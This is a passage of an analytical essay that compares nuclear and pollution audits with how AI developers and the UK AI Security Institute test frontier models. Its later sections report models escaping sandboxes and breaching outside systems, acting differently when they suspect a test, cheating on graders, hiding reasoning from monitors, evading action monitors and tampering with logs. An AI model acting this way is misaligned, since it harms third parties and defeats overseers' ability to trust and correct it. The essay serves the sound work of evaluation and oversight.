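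The audit works like a stocktake. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure 118 kg, they have to decide whether the 2 kg difference is measurement error or theft. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

The operator supplies the records and often much of the equipment, so the IAEA concentrates on protecting its own evidence from tampering by the operator. Inspectors close containers with numbered seals, and staff in Vienna later compare the marks inside a metal seal with photographs taken before its use. The IAEA's cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, and they cryptographically sign each image so that later changes can be detected. When inspectors share an instrument with the operator, they want a signed copy of the data, taken as close to the sensor as possible, and they check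 the instrument against their own reference material. Plant workers may draw a sample while an inspector watches, but it travels under seal to a laboratory that the IAEA runs or has approved. At some plants, inspectors can also arrive at short notice, which leaves the operator less time to hide anything.

In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples from a North Korean plant showed that the country had separated plutonium several times. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount once, in 1990. Inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites that they believed held the waste, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

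Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the uranium fuel that Iraq had declared. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that were not on the inspectors' list. The audit had been falsely reassuring because it was right about the declared fuel. In 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to turn that fuel into a bomb between two inspections, but the war cut it short. Better seals and cameras could have helped against the crash effort, but not against enrichment at undeclared facilities.

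The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to adopt. A country that does so must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings on those sites, and some places elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough if they are already on a site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that ended years ago. The IAEA can compare each new declaration with satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments.

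These arrangements give the IAEA control over its raw evidence and, under the protocol, more say in where it inspects. Its member states pay about €150 million a year for them, and the countries under inspection let outside inspectors into sensitive sites. About 140 countries apply the protocol, but a government planning a secret programme has a reason not to. A government can also withdraw its cooperation, and a signature proving that nobody has altered an image does not help inspectors if the government withholds the image. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and withheld the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras, and in 2022 it had cameras removed.

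The uncertainty in plutonium accounting also grows with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors there have to rely on more frequent checks, and on cameras and seals that show whether anything has moved.

### Auditors the factory cannot choose

The IAEA has its own inspectors, while the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors since 1996. The regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants and requires the most polluting ones to submit an auditor's report each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper: auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

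Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half of the plants, chosen at random, had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

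The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking too good.

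Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29% of readings as legal when they were not. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors joining the new system. Under the old system, auditors had mostly been reporting what the plants paying them wanted. Outside evaluators paid by AI developers may have a similar incentive.

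The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. Assigning auditors by lottery would not be enough without the repeat readings, because a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose.

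About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. This evidence is weaker than the result on false reports, because the difference came mostly from water pollution and shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately, and they were the ones that reduced it.

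In the experiment, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the plant's spending on cleaner equipment, and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they checked.

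Plants still knew the date of the auditor's visit, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The surprise readings would catch some of this, but they covered only a fifth of the visits. A plant could also avoid the audit by not filing a report, though it risked a penalty. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the new system did not file one, roughly the same share as before the experiment.

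## How a laboratory's own capability test becomes a safety decision

Plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors, but the regulator set the pollution limits and decided whom to punish. An AI developer usually sets the limit, runs the test and judges the result for its own models. OpenAI did all three in 2026 when it assessed how well its model GPT-6 Astra could carry out cyberattacks. It gave the model its highest risk rating, but at each step it had choices that could have led to a lower one.

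### Defining the threshold

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

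This definition has no numbers, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened". The more strictly the company reads those words, the fewer models will qualify.

A laboratory keeps some discretion even when its thresholds are numerical. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that automate AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement a year, the threshold is 81-fold. If Anthropic instead estimates the normal rate at twelvefold, the threshold rises to 144-fold, and a year of hundredfold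 progress no longer crosses it.

The developer can also change the threshold, whereas a bank running low on capital cannot rewrite the Basel formula. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Some revision is reasonable in such a young field, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

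### Choosing the tasks and the version

Nobody can test a model on every well-protected system, so the developer picks a sample of tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym. A developer that reported only the newer tasks would make Astra look much weaker. But the original ExploitBench had become useless for comparing strong models, since none can score above 100%.

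OpenAI also worked with Irregular, an outside security firm whose tasks use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so which challenges Astra solved and how well protected those systems were matter more than its 62% failure rate. A developer could truthfully cite that rate to play down the result.

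The developer also chooses which checkpoint to test, and an early one may be weaker than the model it releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed, so the improvement was probably real.

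### Elicitation and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting it to show its full ability. They first have to get past its safety training, which makes it refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, on the company's own set of attempts to get around that training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who left such safeguards on could easily mistake refusals for a lack of skill.

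They then decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds on 5% of tries, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. With fifty tries, that chance rises to 92%.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 50 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
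| 15% | 80% | Over 99% |

Better prompts and tools raise the model's chance of success on each try, which adds to the effect of allowing more tries. If that chance rises from 5% to 15%, the model needs five tries instead of fourteen to have at least an even chance of succeeding once.

An attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Fifty tries would cost $8,400 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins in a test described below. A tester who stops after ten failures has learned fairly little, because a model with a 26% chance of success per try would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

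These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A model might instead solve the same one task in twenty every time and never solve the others. Its average would also be 5%, but extra attempts would not help it. Testers can tell the two cases apart by looking at the results for each task, which readers don't have if they see only the average.

Limiting the length of each run can also turn successes into failures. For its harder standard hacking exercises, AISI reports using five runs of up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In its later test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million tokens per run would have turned at least half of the model's successes into failures.

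A model's failure on a capability test shows little about what it can do unless the developer also discloses the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the safeguards in place. The failure is stronger evidence if another model succeeds under the same conditions, because this shows that the task is possible and the equipment works. Even then, a model that recognises the test may hold back, and more attempts will not necessarily fix that.

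### From scores to a verdict

Suppose a developer gives a model ten tries at each of twenty tasks, and the model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try. The developer can report an average success rate of about 5%, or that the model solved about eight of the twenty tasks at least once. The success rate is more useful for judging how reliable the model is, and the number of tasks solved is more useful for judging what a patient attacker could do with it.

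Someone then has to decide whether the scores cross the threshold. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It ran more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. In the meantime, Astra's classification depended on whether the company required proof of danger, which would have kept the model at High, or proof of safety, which would have meant treating it as Critical from the start.

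A lower rating can save the developer money, because the Critical rating requires stronger safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. But a developer also has a reason to report a high score, unlike a bank, which gains nothing by reporting a high value-at-risk (VaR). A high score for finding software flaws can help the developer sell its model to companies that want to fix them.

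Finally, the developer writes the public report. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with every release, but also promises separate analyses of significantly more capable models. It may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but says it will acknowledge each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version misled readers.

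Such a report can be candid about its limitations. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, considers these reports valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An outsider can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it published, but not whether it left out contrary evidence.

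### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

None of the three companies' frameworks requires anyone outside the company to approve the verdict. The table describes Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework as of April 2025 (before its rewrite), and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the tests | The company, and outsiders "as appropriate" | The company, and outsiders in some cases | The company, which designs its own "early warning evaluations" |
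| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A governance body within the company |
| When outsiders take part | Required only for the most capable models, and only if the public report is heavily redacted | When the company thinks deeper testing is warranted and outside testing is feasible | At the company's discretion |

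Anthropic promises that its risk reports will include evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", but it doesn't specify what would make an outside test appropriate, which leaves it a lot of freedom. Its own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.

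Anthropic's decision-makers inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, after making the decision. Both must approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This is a useful check on the most tempting excuse, but Anthropic decides how heavily its case depends on that argument.

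An outside review of the report is required only if two conditions hold. Anthropic must have concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and its leaders or the trust must judge that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the company's conclusions. A model that could help experts develop a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger the review, although the trust can ask for one at any time. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

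The frameworks also differ in which abilities they cover. Anthropic's table of thresholds includes chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, but has no separate row for cyberattacks. The ability for which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating would therefore not, by itself, cross a threshold at Anthropic. A bank, by contrast, must hold capital against mortgages even if it leaves them out of its own list of risks.

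The companies sometimes go beyond what their frameworks require. OpenAI used Irregular's tests for Astra, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic activated part of its policy the same month. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These costly steps count against the view that developers always choose the convenient verdict, but they are voluntary, so the companies can also drop them.

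### A government test on the government's own network

AISI checked OpenAI's Critical rating more independently. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far, and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into it without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness.

The institute controlled the test network, the goal and the publication of the result. It spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But the institute could not have run this test without the cooperation of OpenAI, which supplied the models. GPT-6.2 Astra was not yet public when the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November, and the institute needed a version with the cyber safeguards switched off.

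Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. The institute gave the models only one objective, which was to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

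| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Result | Failed every attempt | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models succeeded often enough that the usual problem of interpreting a failed test does not arise. The institute thought better tools or bigger budgets could improve the results further, but the existing results are enough to conclude that the models can pass the test.

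However, the institute had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside. This weakens the result somewhat, because OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "end-to-end" attacks and the models skipped an early stage. It does not overturn the result, because a real attacker would also notice and exploit an accidental flaw, and the models still had to defeat the protected services. The error also shows that an independent test can be faulty, which is a reason to publish its faults, as the institute did.

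Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no defenders responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off, and the network's security updates predated September 2026. The test was harder in other ways, because the network had no staff to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models. The results fit the second part of the Critical definition, which covers a new attack on a well-protected target by a model given only a goal. A test on one simulated network cannot show that the models meet the first part, which requires success against many real systems.

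The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating and three months after the company gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating. The test therefore confirmed ratings that OpenAI had already announced. If a developer is tempted to understate danger, testing a model it rated lower is more revealing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower rating, failed every attempt. Since the other two models showed that the network could be broken into, Sol's failure is reasonable evidence that OpenAI was right to rate it lower, at least for this kind of attack.

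### Why developers still run most of the tests

A developer can test a model throughout its training, while an outsider usually has to wait for access. That delay matters because models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after rating GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model broke into the Zero Energy test range for about 40% of what it cost the older one. Outsiders also struggle to build tests quickly enough. Zero Energy took five months to make, and both Astra models beat it the first time the institute tried them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. A backtest of a bank's trading model doesn't become outdated in this way, because each trading day adds new data.

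Developers also tend to be better at elicitation. They know how they trained the model and which tools it works well with, and they can train it further for a test. This skill helps most when they want to find dangerous capabilities. A team under pressure to release a model may know how to get a higher score but run out of time to try.

The security argument for in-house testing is more doubtful. Fewer people handle the unprotected model, and fewer details of dangerous tests leave the company. But in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI had run itself with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.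 OpenAI now wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that those institutions can evaluate models before release.

These arguments support letting developers test their models early and often, but they don't justify giving developers the final say on the results, especially since their mistakes are so hard to detect afterwards. A bank can check its VaR against trading results every day, but a developer that concludes its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack has no comparable results to check against. A year with no known attacks might mean that the developer was right, that nobody skilled had tried, or that an attacker had succeeded without being noticed.

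Outsiders can repeat the test with more effort, as AISI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on the models and versions they can obtain. Without such a repeat, a wrong verdict may be discovered only when someone is harmed. The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a trading loss that exceeds a bank's VaR. However, a bank's shareholders normally bear such a loss first, whereas part of this one fell on another company.

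## When the tested model supplies the evidence about itself

AISI controlled the Zero Energy network, but OpenAI's models still produced the behaviour it recorded there. A model cannot fake a successful break-in but could fail on purpose, so in a test of skill, this dependence on the model's behaviour matters mainly when the model fails. In a test of safe behaviour it matters every time, because a model can behave well on purpose. Evaluators rely mostly on what the model does in the test and on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

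Evaluators use a model's behaviour in tests to infer how it will act in ordinary use. If it leaves a tempting password alone in 97 of 100 test runs, they expect it to do so about as often outside the tests. They assume that the model either cannot tell a test from ordinary use or acts the same way in both.

Evaluators infer from the chain of thought what the model is planning and why. If the model leaves a password unused and writes that it has no permission to use it, they conclude that it held back because of the rule, not because it overlooked the password. This inference assumes that the model needs the written text to reach its decision, and that nothing has shaped the text to suit its readers.

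UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties such inferences rely on are weakening. The institute had predicted this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some of the changes came faster than the institute expected.

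### What the 96% figure counted

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests. This figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test or changed its behavior as a result.

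The figure would also matter less if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use. A model that always suspected a test, and always behaved well because of it, would be odd but safe. To check whether this model is equally suspicious in ordinary use, evaluators would need the same count from there.

Anthropic counted only transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity connected its awareness to a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for taking these readings reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and an AI judge scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meeting this standard. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

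This is closer to a measure of changed behaviour, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not say which way awareness shifted the model's choices, or how far. The judge may also have linked awareness to choices the model would have made anyway.

The rate of rule-breaking to expect in ordinary use depends heavily on how much a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behavior. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 test runs and breaks a rule in 3 of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference, the model should break the rule about 3% of the time in ordinary use. If suspicion always makes it follow the rule, all three violations came from the four runs in which it suspected nothing, and the rate in ordinary use could be 75%. Comparing the runs with and without suspicion would not establish the size of the effect,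 because four runs are too few and the scenarios that aroused no suspicion may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the drop. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed over the same two explanations in October, when models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in their experiments, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's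 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Experiments on whether behaviour changes

An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only what the model knows about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The task was a trap with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%.

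Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of traps, where it cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws, and overall it seemed to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. An evaluator who used only the traps would have thought the model far more honest than it was. Nobody appears to have designed this difference between its behaviour on traps and on other tasks, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised emissions tests.

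The evidence is thin, because the work took a couple of days and included only one ordinary task, and peralice calls all of it very tentative. The extra line also told the model two things, that it was in a test and that the test measured behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives a reason to take the second seriously. In that study, a model mentioned alignment tests more often as its training for general ability went on, and it often identified them correctly. But it did not seem mainly concerned with whether a scenario was real, and it came to favour hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions. Fable 5.2 may likewise have responded to a hint about how it would be marked. Either way, its score in the trap is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

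A model's belief that it is being tested can also become an excuse for worse behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI ran with live internet access. An evaluator might dismiss these actions because the model thought it was in a simulation.

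Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that reading by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. That seems right, since otherwise a model could get any bad result dismissed by writing that it doubted the situation was real.

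### What written reasoning adds

A model's actions often leave its reasons unclear. If it deletes a log file, it may be tidying up or hiding something, and its chain of thought may show which. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's chain of thought during programming tasks. Reading the chain of thought could catch cheating far better than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the reader was the weaker model.

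Reading a model's chain of thought works best when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. METR (2025) discusses a Google DeepMind study which found that the chain of thought is more faithful in such cases. Without help, two Gemini models in the study failed to disguise their reasoning on difficult science questions. An evaluator can therefore trust what a model writes about a long, difficult plan more than what it writes about a short one.

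But models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the institute estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. This ability may not carry over to other tasks, such as planning to steal data. If it does, an innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence than it was a year ago that a model isn't planning something harmful.

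Models also seem to adjust what they write. Ifeng reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. During a test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The institute found that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It found this only under explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it unprompted.

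The developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind concedes that Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling their own written reasoning, and called this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. These admissions are easier to believe because the companies have little to gain from making them.

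The alternative, monitoring only a model's actions, has also become less reliable. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

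For now, an admission is much stronger evidence than its absence. A model has little reason to invent a plan to cheat, so evaluators can usually believe one they find. If they find none, the model may have had no such plan, or it may have had one and not written it down.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

A developer can also damage the chain of thought by training the model on it. Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought, and too much of this training taught the model to hide its intentions while it kept cheating.

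Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the highest score. Suppose a model gets one point for passing a task, and an honest attempt passes 60% of the time. A shortcut, which scores well without doing the task properly, always passes. The developer then adds a one-point penalty for discussing a shortcut in the written reasoning.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
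| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

If the developer doesn't penalize the model for mentioning a shortcut, the model gains nothing by keeping quiet, so what it writes can be a fair record of what it does. A developer who adds the penalty wants the model to stop taking the shortcut, but the model scores best by taking it and not mentioning it. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend any deception.

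The penalty can make transcripts less reliable for people who read them later. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20 of 100 tasks and admits to 18 of them. Of the 82 transcripts with no admission, 2 hide a shortcut. If the penalty trains the model to admit to only 13, then 7 of the 87 transcripts with no admission hide one. A transcript with no admission is now about three times as likely to be misleading, even though the model takes just as many shortcuts.

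### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

A developer can avoid this damage by never rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This takes some restraint, because a developer that finds troubling reasoning has to fix the cause and leave the text alone. It still takes less effort than the other safeguards, and it protects evidence that is hard to restore.

A developer with such a rule could still break it by mistake, for example if a penalty meant for the model's answers also covered its reasoning, so it also has to check what its training software rewards. Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. The same model writes both its reasoning and its answers, so training it to sound harmless in one may affect the other. A developer could also keep choosing the checkpoint whose reasoning raises the fewest alarms, which would select for reasoning that looks clean without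 ever penalizing it directly.

Outsiders can check little of this from a finished model, because they would need to see how the developer trained it. The rule also does not address models that simply need to write less.

### More realistic tests

The obvious response to evaluation awareness is to make tests resemble real work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistencies in a test's data or in the responses of its simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. AISI has built simulations of AI companies' internal work to see whether models would sabotage safety research, and has tried them on pre-release versions of Anthropic's models. These simulations are better tests than an obvious trap, but evaluators cannot be sure that a model suspected nothing just because it didn't say so.

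Realism also conflicts with safety. The most realistic test of a model's hacking ability gives it a real network, and AISI's exercise with live internet access affected outsiders. The institute no longer enables internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but perhaps easier for models to recognise as tests.

Evaluators can also stop trying to hide the test and measure how knowing about it changes the model's behaviour, as peralice did. They run a task with and without a clear statement that it is a test. If the model behaves much better with the statement, they know to discount its good results. If it behaves equally well in both versions, the finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised the test even without the statement.

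### Records of actual use

A model in ordinary use has no test to recognise. For this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, handle incidents and seek renewed authorisation.

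Records have already revealed behaviour that evaluators were not looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these while gathering material for METR, and only then, in August, found the fourth case.

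Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about the transcripts Anthropic searched, but the first search would have seemed reassuring too. Readers have to trust both the filter and Claude's review.

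Records also come too late to prevent the first harm, and a model with enough access might alter them. OpenAI's agents have already tried to tamper with their own records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, notes that models have so far concealed their misbehaviour badly and left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He still advises overseers to treat everything a model writes as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record it as they would other critical security equipment.

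### Measurements of internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the numbers a model computes as it works, whether or not it mentions a test. The notes *Evaluation Awareness* summarise what Anthropic found when it did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also classified each turn the model took in an exchange.

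| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
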